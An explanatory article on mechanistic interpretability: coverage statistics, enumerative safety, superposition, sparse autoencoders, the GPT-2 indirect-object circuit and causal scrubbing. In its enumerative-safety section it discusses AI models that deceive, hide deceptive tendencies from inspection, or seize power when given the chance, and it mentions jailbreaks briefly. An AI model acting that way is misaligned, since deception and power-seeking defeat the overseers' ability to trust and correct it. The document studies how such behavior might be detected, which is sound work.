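# How much of a language model has been explained: behavioral coverage and the listing of every feature

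## What it means to explain a share of a model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network produces its outputs: which internal quantities it computes, in what order, and what each one does. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compared this to turning a compiled program back into readable source code. Much of the interest comes from safety, because behavioral tests of a language model cover only the inputs somebody thought to try, while an account of the mechanism might also hold for untested inputs.

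No large language model has been fully explained yet, and researchers disagree about what a full explanation would be. One proposal is to explain a large enough share of what the model does, and another is to list everything it represents internally. Both proposals use a few terms for how these models compute.

### How a transformer computes

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words, word fragments and special characters, and produces new text one token at a time. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 has 96. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it, so at any depth the vector equals the original vector plus everything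 the layers have added so far. Elhage and colleagues call this running sum the residual stream. At the end, the model converts the vector at the last position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

A layer has two parts. The attention part contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions in the text. Each head computes a set of weights over the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted mix of the information at those positions, and adds a transformed version of that mix to the current position. Without attention, a model could use only the current token, so it could learn little more than that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

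The other part is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which processes each position separately. It consists of neurons, typically four times as many as there are entries in the residual stream. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The function's output is the neuron's activation, which determines how strongly the neuron contributes to the residual stream. Researchers also use "activations" for all the intermediate numbers in the network.

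Anyone with a copy of the model can record and change any of these numbers, which is more access than neuroscientists have to a brain. It is harder to work out what the numbers mean.

### Features, circuits and crowded neurons

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argued in *Zoom In* that the numbers inside a network have meanings that patient study can recover. In the image classifier InceptionV1, they found neurons that respond to curves at a particular angle and others that respond to dogs' heads in any pose. They called such properties features and proposed that each feature corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, which is a fixed pattern across many neurons or, in the simplest case, a single neuron. The strength of a feature on a given input is roughly how far the activations extend along its direction. With word vectors, for example, subtracting the vector for "man"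 from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result near "queen".

The definition of a feature is fairly loose. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three working definitions without firmly committing to any of them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a recent survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), adds a causal requirement. A feature's activation must predict the presence of a concept and also affect what the model does with that concept.

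Features connect to other features, and a connected set that carries out one behavior is a circuit. In InceptionV1, a car detector draws on detectors for wheels and windows. The standard example in language models is continuing a repeated sequence. Suppose a text runs A B C A B, where each letter is a token, and the model should predict C next. In a small model with two attention layers and no MLPs, two heads are enough to do this. A head in the first layer adds to each position some information about the previous token, so the position of C contains information about B. At the second B, a head in the second layer matches B against this information, attends to C, and raises the probability of C as the next token. The mechanism is more complicated in larger models, which have more layers and MLPs.

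Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. *Towards Monosemanticity*, a 2023 paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. If every neuron stood for one feature, researchers could read circuits off the connections between neurons. But Olah and colleagues point out that when a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the connection between them stands for 25 possible relations, and its weight does not distinguish among them.

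A widely held hypothesis, called superposition, is that a network stores more features than it has neurons by overlapping them. High-dimensional spaces have room for a great many nearly perpendicular directions, so features can share neurons with only some interference. Interference is low when features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together. Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed the effect in networks small enough to inspect completely. They trained one to compress five synthetic features into two dimensions and recover them. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. As the features became rarer, it stored more of them in overlapping directions, and a ReLU at the output filtered out part of the interference.

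Superposition has been shown to occur in toy networks, but it remains a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues give a reason for caution, which is that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

### Looking for the features, and testing them

If features are overlapping directions, one can try to find the directions directly. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Let h be the vector of activations at some point in the model. An encoder E turns h into a longer list of feature strengths z, and a decoder F turns z back into an approximation ĥ of the original:

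z = ReLU(Eh + a), ĥ = Fz + b, with training loss L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The autoencoder learns the constants a and b along with E and F. Each column of F is one dictionary entry, a candidate feature direction. The reconstruction error is the part of the real activations that the dictionary fails to reproduce, and the reconstruction loss, ‖h − ĥ‖², grows with it. The term ‖z‖₁ adds up the feature strengths and pushes most of them to zero. Counting the nonzero strengths would be more direct, but a count has no useful gradient for training. The researcher sets λ, and a higher value leaves fewer features active on each input but usually makes the reconstruction worse. Anthropic used this approach to decompose a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

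A readable dictionary entry may fire on every mention of a topic and still have no influence on the output, so it needs a causal test. The basic test is ablation, which means removing a component to see what changes. A researcher runs the model on a prompt and measures its output, for example by how much higher it scores the right answer than a wrong one, then repeats the run with the component's activation overwritten and compares the two. Common replacement values are zero, the component's average activation, and its activation on an altered version of the prompt. The effect of removing a component is defined only relative to the replacement chosen.

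Ablation can mislead, especially by understating a component's role. Models often have redundant pathways, so ablating a component may have little effect because another does the same job, even if the ablated one was also contributing. Faithfulness tests instead keep the proposed mechanism and remove or scramble everything outside it.

### Coverage as a probability

With these tools a research team can produce an account of how a model handled a particular prompt. Behavioral coverage asks how often that succeeds. Let D be a population of prompts and S a standard that an account must meet. Then

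C(D,S) = the probability that a prompt drawn at random from D has an account that meets S.

In practice, "has an account" means that somebody has produced one, so the figure also depends on the method and how much work the team did. This is acceptable if the team reports both. Leaving D or S unspecified is worse, because the figure then has no definite meaning.

Coverage depends on D, the population of inputs. If a method explains 10% of ordinary conversational prompts and 90% of arithmetic problems, its coverage is 26% when D is four-fifths conversation and one-fifth arithmetic. Reversing the proportions raises coverage to 74%, although nobody has learned anything new about the model. For a claim about everyday use, D should match what users type. For a claim about safety, even that population may be too narrow. Elhage, Hume and colleagues wanted accounts that hold across the full range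 of inputs and also outside it.

Changing the standard S changes the figure just as easily. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in the behavior it describes. The typical circuit would therefore meet a standard of 50% but not one of 90%. Standards can also differ in kind. One team may require that a reader find the account illuminating, while another may require that it correctly predict the result of an ablation.

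Barez and colleagues offer a coverage formula that shows how much the result depends on S. They take a fixed set of components and a set of prompts that exercise one behavior, then count the fraction of prompts on which intervening on those components changes the output measure by at least a threshold τ. Anyone can recompute the result, which is a major strength. But the formula is a lenient standard of explanation, because an effect above τ establishes that the components matter on a prompt without establishing what they compute. A researcher could put the entire network into the set and score close to 100% without explaining anything.

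Even with D and S settled, whether a team has measured coverage depends on how it picks its prompts. Suppose researchers draw 100 prompts at random from a model's normal traffic and reach satisfying accounts for 25. The estimate of coverage is 25%, and the exact binomial method gives a 95% interval of roughly 17% to 35%. Four times as many prompts would cut the interval's width about in half. The interval accounts only for the uncertainty from random sampling, not for disagreement between judges about what counts as satisfying.

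Now suppose the researchers choose the 100 prompts themselves and again succeed on 25. This result can't be used to estimate coverage of the model's normal use. True coverage might be 5% if they chose prompts that suit their method, or 60% if they chose hard puzzles. Choosing a thousand more prompts in the same way would not help, because the error comes from how the prompts are chosen.

The best-known figure in this field comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and reported "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried". That figure depends on which prompts the team tried and on the team's own judgment of what was satisfying. Lindsey and colleagues call the share difficult to quantify and describe their highlighted cases as a biased sample. Many papers report less. Barez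 and colleagues complain that interpretability work often reports selected examples and may omit failures and coverage statistics.

Random sampling also has a limit, because it can miss rare behaviors. Even if all 100 randomly drawn prompts had satisfying accounts, by the same 95% method, up to 3.6% of all prompts could still lack one. For a service that handles a million prompts a day, that is up to 36,000 prompts, and a dangerous behavior could be much rarer.

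The other endpoint, enumerative safety, is a complete list of the model's features. With such a list, one could check claims like "no mechanism here does X" against every entry, without needing a prompt that triggers the mechanism.

### Four questions for any result

Attempts to explain a model's behavior across prompts and attempts to list all its features both tend to produce percentages, which are easy to confuse. A dictionary that reproduces 90% of the variance in a model's activations has not explained the model's behavior on 90% of prompts, and a circuit that recovers 90% of one behavior may not help explain any other.

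1. What did the researchers count? It may be prompts, behaviors, neurons, dictionary entries or variance in activations, and for a sample it matters who or what selected it.
2. What did they accept as explained? The test may be a reader's judgment, a numerical threshold or a successful ablation.
3. What share passed? A share needs a denominator, and a collection of successes often comes without one.
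4. What was left over? The remainder can include failed prompts, reconstruction error and components that nobody could interpret. For a safety claim it may matter more than the share that passed, since a dangerous mechanism could sit there.

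## The 2022 proposal to list every feature

Near the end of *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues make a safety case for listing every feature. They wanted grounds for confidence that a model will never deliberately deceive or manipulate anyone, and nobody knew how to show this. Testing can't settle it, because the claim covers every possible input, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token prompts. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, adds that machine learning normally measures average performance over some distribution of inputs. But "this model will never lie" is a claim about the worst case, including inputs unlike anything in the training data.

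### From a list to a guarantee

The proposal is to check the model's features, which are finite in number, instead of its inputs. Someone who had a list of every feature could make universal statements, such as "no feature in this model is of kind K". This would rule out every circuit that uses a feature of kind K, because a circuit can only use features the model has.

Elhage and colleagues also hoped that a list would help with "unknown unknowns". Someone reading it might find a feature that nobody had thought to look for.

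A footnote in the paper qualifies the argument. A model that represents the world will also represent bad behavior. It could hardly summarize a fraud trial without some representation of deception, so the claim "there is no deception feature" would be false of most capable models, including honest ones. Elhage and colleagues suggest the subtler claim that all the deception features "do not participate in circuits X, Y and Z".

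The subtler claim requires a map of how the features connect, as well as a list of them. The footnote also doesn't specify which circuits X, Y and Z are, and it would be hard for researchers to do so. "The circuits that produce the model's answers" would be too broad, because a model uses its concept of deception when it honestly answers a question about a con artist. The claim would have to be about whatever determines whether the model itself tells the truth, which researchers would have to find first.

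The paper's contribution statement uses the name "enumerative safety" and credits Nelson Elhage with recognizing the idea's potential importance and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, with articulating it further. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, first posted in December 2022, defined it as the "(ambitious!)" idea of understanding every feature in a model and checking them all for undesirable behavior. Olah returned to the idea in May 2023, writing that a complete set of features might give researchers "a hook to enumerate over", though he called this vague and highly speculative.

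### Why a list would amount to solving superposition

A list of neurons is a list of features only if each neuron represents one feature, which is not the case under superposition. Superposition also rules out finding features one at a time by identifying a direction, subtracting it from the activations and looking for the next, because subtracting one feature removes part of any others that overlap with it.

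Conversely, suppose all the feature directions are known and form the columns of a matrix W. The activations are then h = Wx, where x contains the strength of every feature. Because there are more features than neurons, infinitely many values of x give the same h. But if only a few features are active at once, usually only one of those solutions is sparse, and compressed sensing methods can find it. Applying these methods to all of the network's activations would "unfold" it into a larger imaginary network with one neuron for each feature.

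For this reason Elhage and colleagues call any method that can list the features a "solution to superposition". The equivalence requires that the features are sparse and that they are directions, and even then the unfolding works only with high probability.

### Packing sparse features into few dimensions

The experiment behind the proposal used artificial data, so the researchers knew what every feature was. Each input x has n features. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to rebuild it:

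h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training adjusts W and b to reduce the squared error, with more weight on the features that the researchers designated as important.

Without the ReLU, the network never reduces its error by storing more than m features, because the interference adds at least as much error as storing the extra feature removes. With the ReLU, storing more can help. Suppose the network stores two features in one dimension, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0. If only the first feature is present, at full strength, then h = 1. The decoder computes 1 and −1, and the ReLU turns the −1 into 0, which is the right answer. The second feature works the same way with the signs reversed. If both are present at full strength, they cancel and the network outputs 0 for both. But if each occurs independently on 10% of inputs, they coincide on only 1%, whereas a network that ignored the second feature would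 get it wrong on 10%.

At 80% sparsity, the five-feature network described earlier stored four features in its two dimensions, as two opposite pairs, and dropped the fifth. At 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

Networks can also compute with overlapping features. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 neurons to take the absolute value of 100 features. The simple method uses two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When features were common, each neuron handled a single feature, but when they were very rare, every neuron handled many. If real models do the same, someone who studies them one neuron at a time could miss circuits as well as stored information.

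The switch between these arrangements was often abrupt. With two features and one dimension, the researchers varied how often the features occurred and how important the second one was. The second feature was either missing, sharing the dimension or occupying it alone, and the boundaries between these outcomes looked sharp. Each arrangement has its own loss curve, and the best arrangement changes where two curves cross. The researchers took this as a reason for hope, because if there is a range of conditions with no superposition at all, it may be possible to eliminate superposition completely.

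The basic results are solid. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and the nonprofit Redwood Research each reproduced some of them independently. In comments published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the two-feature case exactly, leaving out b, and found that one of the transitions is smooth rather than sharp. Redwood found that the boundaries look quite different with other activation functions. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what carries over to real networks. Later research has questioned how much superposition prevents people from reading neurons directly.

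Compressed sensing also limits how many features can fit. To recover any vector of n entries, at most k of them nonzero, from m numbers, one needs

m ≥ C·k·log(n/k)

for some constant C. If k stays fixed, n can grow exponentially with m, which would make a complete list hopelessly long. In the toy model, however, the number of active features grows with the total. Writing p = 1 − S for how often a feature occurs, k is roughly pn, and the limit becomes

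n ≤ m / (C·p·log(1/p))

Doubling the dimensions now only doubles the maximum number of features. Making the features rarer has a larger effect. If each one occurs on one input in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the maximum rises fiftyfold.

The proof assumes that the network recovers every sufficiently sparse input almost exactly and that the compression roughly preserves the lengths of sparse vectors. It gives no figure for a real model because nobody knows C or how often the model's features occur. Still, rare features take up little space, so a model could represent a great many of them. Elhage and colleagues note that language models had information about several of the paper's authors, who presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens.

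### Three ways to get a list

One way is to build models without superposition. In the toy networks this is easy, because a penalty on the hidden activations, like the ‖z‖₁ term in a sparse autoencoder, removes superposition, though it also makes the network less accurate. In a real model the drop in accuracy could be large, because superposition may let a network perform like one with many more neurons. But models are limited mainly by computation, and a network that activates only some of its neurons on each input can have more neurons for the same amount of computation. Many large models already work this way, in a design called mixture of experts. Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer later trained toy networks with one feature per neuron and reported that, at least in some limits, this may not reduce accuracy. More recently, researchers have trained language models to be sparse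 for similar reasons.

Another way is to leave the model alone and learn a dictionary afterwards. This can't harm the model's performance, but Elhage and colleagues expected it to be harder in other respects:

- Nobody knows how many features to look for. A list of neurons has an end, while a dictionary can always be larger.
- The computation is enormous. The data would be something like millions of neurons by billions of tokens, and the dictionary might need a thousand or more times as many entries as there are neurons.
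- The entries are not parts of the network, so researchers have to relate them back to the actual neurons and weights.
- Training has already packed the features together, and nothing in the later analysis pushes them apart.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI safety company Conjecture tried this on artificial data with known features. Their sparse autoencoder recovered the features almost perfectly, and they found promising ways to estimate the number of features, such as comparing autoencoders of different sizes. Their first results on a small language model were inconclusive. Dictionaries still became the main approach, and by 2024 Anthropic had trained one with 34 million entries.

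Researchers can also combine the two approaches by training a model with less superposition and then learning a dictionary for what remains. Elhage and colleagues argue that a small reduction in superposition should barely hurt performance, because training settles on an amount at which small changes hardly affect the loss. They thought all three approaches were feasible for someone who doesn't need a competitive model, but very difficult to apply to a modern language model.

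Explaining only part of the model's behavior would be easier. In one toy network, features that tended to occur together ended up in nearly perpendicular directions, so researchers could almost ignore superposition on a narrow set of inputs that involves only such a group. But this would not meet Elhage and colleagues' demand for explanations that hold on all inputs, including unfamiliar ones.

A dictionary doesn't fully meet that demand either. The autoencoder learns it from the model's activations on a sample of text, and gets no evidence of a feature that is never active in that sample. The dictionary could therefore miss the features that are most important to find, such as those behind a harmful behavior that only an unusual trigger sets off.

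### Why a sample cannot replace the list

Even if a list of 34 million features existed and a reader could tell which ones were harmful, reading it at one feature a minute would take about 280 working years of 2,000 hours each. The reader might be tempted to check a random sample instead.

If a fraction q of the features is harmful, a sample of 300 misses all of them with probability (1 − q)³⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when q is about 1%. So if all 300 turn out to be harmless, the reader can be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the list is harmful. (The two-sided method used earlier for prompts would give 1.2%.) But 1% of 34 million is 340,000 features. To lower that limit to 1,000, the reader would have to check about 102,000 features and find no harmful ones. If only one feature on the list were harmful, the reader would have to check 95% of the list, or 32.3 million features, to have a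 95% chance of finding it.

Random testing of prompts has the same statistical limits, so a list that people only sample loses most of its advantage. Amodei illustrates that advantage with jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. Developers can discover a jailbreak only by finding a prompt that works, but if they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and work out what dangerous knowledge the model has.

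Olah suggests two ways to make a long list manageable. First, features often come in families, such as neurons that each respond to a particular word in a particular language, and a reader who understands the pattern could check a whole family at once. This saves a lot of work but could miss a member that doesn't follow the pattern. Second, an AI system could check the features. Olah accepts that this may be necessary, but he worries about trusting one AI to audit another. If the auditor is unreliable for the same reasons as other safety methods, they could all fail together.

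Reading every entry still doesn't show that the list is complete. *Toy Models* could assume its list was complete because its authors had invented the features. In a real model, it is hard to know that you haven't missed a feature, a problem *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* raises about proving that a model has no deception circuits. Anthropic's researchers thought there might be orders of magnitude more features than their 34 million entries.

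### Whether a complete list would be enough

*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a 2023 essay, calls enumerative safety "doomed from the start". Its main objection is that features are not good or bad in themselves. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that warns people about guns. Broader abilities, such as hacking or awareness of its own situation, make a model dangerous, and these can be built from ordinary features. To be aware of its situation, a model might use features for the date, its location and what its users need, and removing them would make it worse at its job.

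The essay also quotes an argument by Hubinger that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception at all. A factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan to do so, but might still seize it when the chance comes. Someone who read the model's features beforehand would then find no such plan.

Another, weaker objection in the essay is that superposition would force researchers to go through every set of neurons, or every direction, which is computationally impossible. Dictionary learning avoids this by producing a limited number of candidate directions, although they may be the wrong ones.

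*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, questions whether a complete list is possible even in principle. There is good evidence that models represent many things as directions, but checking every feature works as a strategy only if everything relevant in the computation has its own direction and people can understand each one. Some directions might be like a loop counter in a program, which makes sense only to someone who knows the program. Other knowledge might have no direction at all. A chess-playing network could move its knights correctly using many small circuits and rules of thumb, without any feature for the rule about how knights move. A tendency to deceive could be spread through a model in the same way, so even a perfect list of features would not include it.

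The claim about circuits X, Y and Z partly answers the objection about combinations, since it concerns how features work together, but it is much harder to check. A list of 34 million features contains about 580 trillion pairs, and a circuit may involve dozens of features. Researchers could use the model's weights to narrow the search to strongly connected features, but they would still have to recognize that a particular set of ordinary features, working together, amounts to deceiving the user. That requires explaining how features produce particular behaviors, so even a complete list would leave much of the work that behavioral coverage measures undone.

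## One behavior explained in detail: indirect objects in GPT-2 small

Explaining how a model's parts work together to produce a behavior is slow, even for a simple behavior in a small model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes one kind of sentence. An example is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave".

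The researchers chose this task partly because a simple algorithm solves it: find the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the remaining one. Much of what language models do has no such obvious algorithm, so success on this task is weak evidence that other behaviors can be explained. The range of prompts was also narrow, because the researchers made them by filling 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects, with the two names in either order.

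The researchers measured the behavior by the logit difference, which is the model's score (logit) for the right name, "Mary", minus its score for "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the other. The right name scored higher in 99.3% of sentences. These figures compare only the two names. The right name's probability among all possible next words averaged 49%, since the model also gives probability to words like "the". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the task and reports an accuracy of 79.7% in its own setup.

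### How the heads choose a name

The researchers worked backward from the output, using a method they call path patching. They ran the model on a sentence but gave one head the output it would have on a similar sentence with three unrelated names. They let this change reach only one destination, such as the final scores, and held the other heads fixed. If the logit difference fell, the head had been sending useful information to that destination. They first found the heads that affect the output directly, then the heads that affect those heads. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes.

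| Class | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal its position |
| Induction | 4 | Signal the same repetition by attending to "went" |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", use these signals to turn the name movers away from "John" |
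| Name-mover | 3 | At "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | Help to produce the answer if the name movers are removed |

The researchers also checked whether the heads do what their labels suggest. For the name movers, they calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the output's five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

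The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) turned out to send two signals, one about where the first "John" is and one about the name itself. Wang and colleagues separated them by replacing these heads' output with their output on altered sentences. The resulting logit difference was roughly

2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 if the position signal is correct and −1 if it points to the other name, and t is 1, 0 or −1 if the name signal is correct, unrelated or reversed. Position therefore matters more than the name. With both signals reversed, the measured difference was −3.16, so the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

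Surprisingly, removing all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads took over. The researchers suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network, but they did not test this.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the whole circuit, the researchers replaced the output of every attention head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a name should come next. Write M for the full model, C for the circuit and F for the average logit difference. Faithfulness requires F(C) to be close to F(M), and the share of the behavior recovered is

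100% × F(C) / F(M)

The circuit fell short of the model's 3.56 by 0.46, so it recovered 87%.

That figure includes the contribution of the MLPs, which the researchers left running throughout. Removing any single MLP after the first layer did little damage, but removing all of them made the model unable to do the task. The account doesn't explain what the MLPs contribute.

Faithfulness can also miss redundant parts. If a model has two identical mechanisms and either is enough, a circuit with only one of them will be perfectly faithful. Completeness tests for this by removing the same set of heads K from both the circuit and the model. For every possible K, the gap

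|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could try only some of them. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps. But when they searched for bad cases by adding one head at a time to K, they found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the behavior itself. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody had an explanation for them.

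The minimality test checks whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. A head passes if, for some set K of other heads, removing it along with K makes a noticeable difference compared with removing K alone. Every head passed, though some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference. Some other published circuits have more unnecessary parts. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* examined six and found that, in two of them, removing 20% of the connections had little effect on how well the circuit approximated the model.

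Faithfulness alone is not enough to judge a circuit. A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers, had a gap of only 0.1 from the full model, compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. But it failed the easier completeness tests, which the larger circuit passed. Leaving out heads that lower the right answer's score can improve a circuit's faithfulness while making it a worse account of the model.

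The account did help to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by picking the name that isn't repeated, repeating both names should cause errors. The researchers added "Mary had a good day" between the sentence that introduces both names and the one in which John gives something away. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7% without the added sentence. When the added sentence was about John instead, the error rate was 0.4%. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and that they don't fully understand what the heads do on them.

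### Causal scrubbing

The tests so far ask whether the right heads are in the circuit. They don't directly check what each head is supposed to compute. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, also from 2022, does this by swapping activations between inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies that a swap should be harmless. Suppose an explanation says that one part of a network checks whether a number is greater than 3. Then its activation for the number 5 should be interchangeable with its activation for 8. The method works as follows:

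1. Write the explanation as a diagram that gives the role of each important part and the inputs it depends on.
2. Choose an input at random and start from the model's output.
3. For each important part that feeds into the output, choose another random input on which that part's supposed result is the same. Compute the part's activation from the new input.
4. For parts that the explanation calls unimportant, use their activations on an unrelated random input.
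5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for whatever feeds into each important part, back to the start of the network.
6. Average the model's performance over many such runs and compare it with the original.

If the explanation is right, performance should hardly change. Redwood Research prefers real activations from other inputs to zeros or averages, which can put the model in a state it doesn't normally enter. A swapped activation looks normal but is unrelated to the right answer.

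*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applied the method to induction heads, the second-layer heads that continue repeated sequences, in a model with two attention layers and no MLPs. The original model had a loss of 0.160 on the chosen text, where a lower loss means better prediction of the next token. Giving the induction heads' output from unrelated text raised the loss to 0.213. If the loss is L after scrubbing, the score is

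100% × (0.213 − L) / (0.213 − 0.160)

The standard two-head account of this mechanism scored only 35%. The researchers then allowed more information to reach the induction heads.

| What the induction heads use, according to the hypothesis | Score |
|---|---|
| The tokens themselves and one previous-token head | 35% |
| Also the average effect of other first-layer heads' attention to the current and previous tokens | 62% |
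| Also the token two places back, when deciding where to attend | 76% |
| Also the unaltered output of four first-layer heads, when deciding where to attend | 91% |
| The 76% hypothesis, with three heads treated as if they attended only to the current token when the induction head forms its search | 86% |

The researchers preferred the explanation that scored 86% to the one that scored 91% because it is more specific about what the heads do. A vague explanation permits fewer swaps, so it has fewer chances to fail. Errors also build up when an explanation makes several claims. When the claims in the explanation that scored 35% were tested separately, the one about what the induction heads copy scored 90%, the one about how they recognize a position scored 79%, and the one about what they search for scored 51%.

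Variengien, who co-wrote the indirect-object paper, later scrubbed its circuit. When he let every MLP operate normally, the circuit recovered 50% of the logit difference, compared with the 87% reported in the paper. In a stricter test that preserved only direct interactions between heads inside the circuit, it recovered 22%. The standard deviations across sentences were 57 and 64 percentage points. He concluded that the explanation was worse than he had thought, though not bad enough to strongly question the paper's claims.

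Such a percentage is hard to interpret. Redwood's explanation of a small network that checks whether parentheses balance scored 72%, even though the scrubbed network's loss was 1.22 and giving every sequence the same probability of being balanced would have produced a loss of only 0.573. The score was high because 0% on that scale was the loss with randomly shuffled labels, which is very high when the network is confident in its answers.

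A high score doesn't prove that an explanation is correct either. If two features always occur together in the data, causal scrubbing can't show which one a part of the model detects. It can also give too high a score to an explanation that leaves out inhibitory parts, such as the negative name movers. Buck Shlegeris, who worked on both the circuit and causal scrubbing, later wrote that the disappointing results led Redwood to stop its interpretability research. He now thinks researchers should judge methods by how well they work on practical tasks.

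### The score depends on the test

Even without causal scrubbing, small changes in method change the circuit's score a lot. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. They varied the test of the indirect-object circuit and obtained scores from below 0% to above 100%. A negative score means that the circuit gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one, and a score above 100% means that it puts the right name further ahead than the full model does.

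Some of the choices they varied are:

- **Heads or connections.** Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating connections gave substantially higher scores. When Miller and colleagues also restricted the circuit to its specified token positions, the median was well over 100%, although this version best matches the original hypothesis.
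- **Replacement values.** Activations from another sentence gave lower scores than averages did, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, have since proposed another option, the constant that does the least damage to the model's performance.
- **Token positions.** Scores fell when the test ignored the circuit's claims about where in the sentence each head matters.
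- **The order of averaging.** The 87% figure divides one average by another. Calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging gives a higher result. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the circuit scores 100%. But the separate scores are 75% and 200%, which average about 138%.

The ratio can give odd results in other models too. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports scores equivalent to 348% for one circuit and 7% for another.

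Some of these choices have a right answer; for example, a circuit made of connections should be tested on connections. But the replacement value partly determines what the circuit must explain. Replacing activations with zeros removes the information that a name should come next, so the circuit must supply it to pass. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences keeps that information, so the circuit only has to select the name. Miller and colleagues showed the same effect in tiny transformers built to run known programs. Three automatic methods seemed to miss parts of the true circuit, but only because the answer key was based on zeros and the methods used swapped activations. When both used the same kind of replacement, all three methods found the circuit perfectly.

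Behavioral coverage depends heavily on the choice of test. If an explanation must recover 80% of the logit difference, the indirect-object circuit passes under the original test and fails under both versions of causal scrubbing, even though the model and the explanation are the same. A coverage figure therefore needs to be reported with the ablation and the averaging used, as well as the threshold.

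It also matters whether the standard applies to the average or to each sentence. In Miller and colleagues' tests, the middle half of sentence scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers scored tens of thousands of percent. Where the spread is that wide, at least a quarter of sentences would fail a standard that required each one to score between 80% and 120%. The average can still be 87%, because sentences that score too high offset those that score too low.

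### Different explanations can pass the same test

Even if researchers agree on a test, more than one explanation might get a perfect score. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could check a huge number of candidate explanations. One network used two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

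The researchers found 85 circuits inside this network that computed XOR perfectly on their own. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logical operations, or about 45,500 in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for places where the network might implement them. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so they could not establish which algorithm the network used or where.

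Larger networks made the problem worse. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several tasks reduced the number, at least up to four tasks. In part of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the researchers found 3,209 valid circuits.

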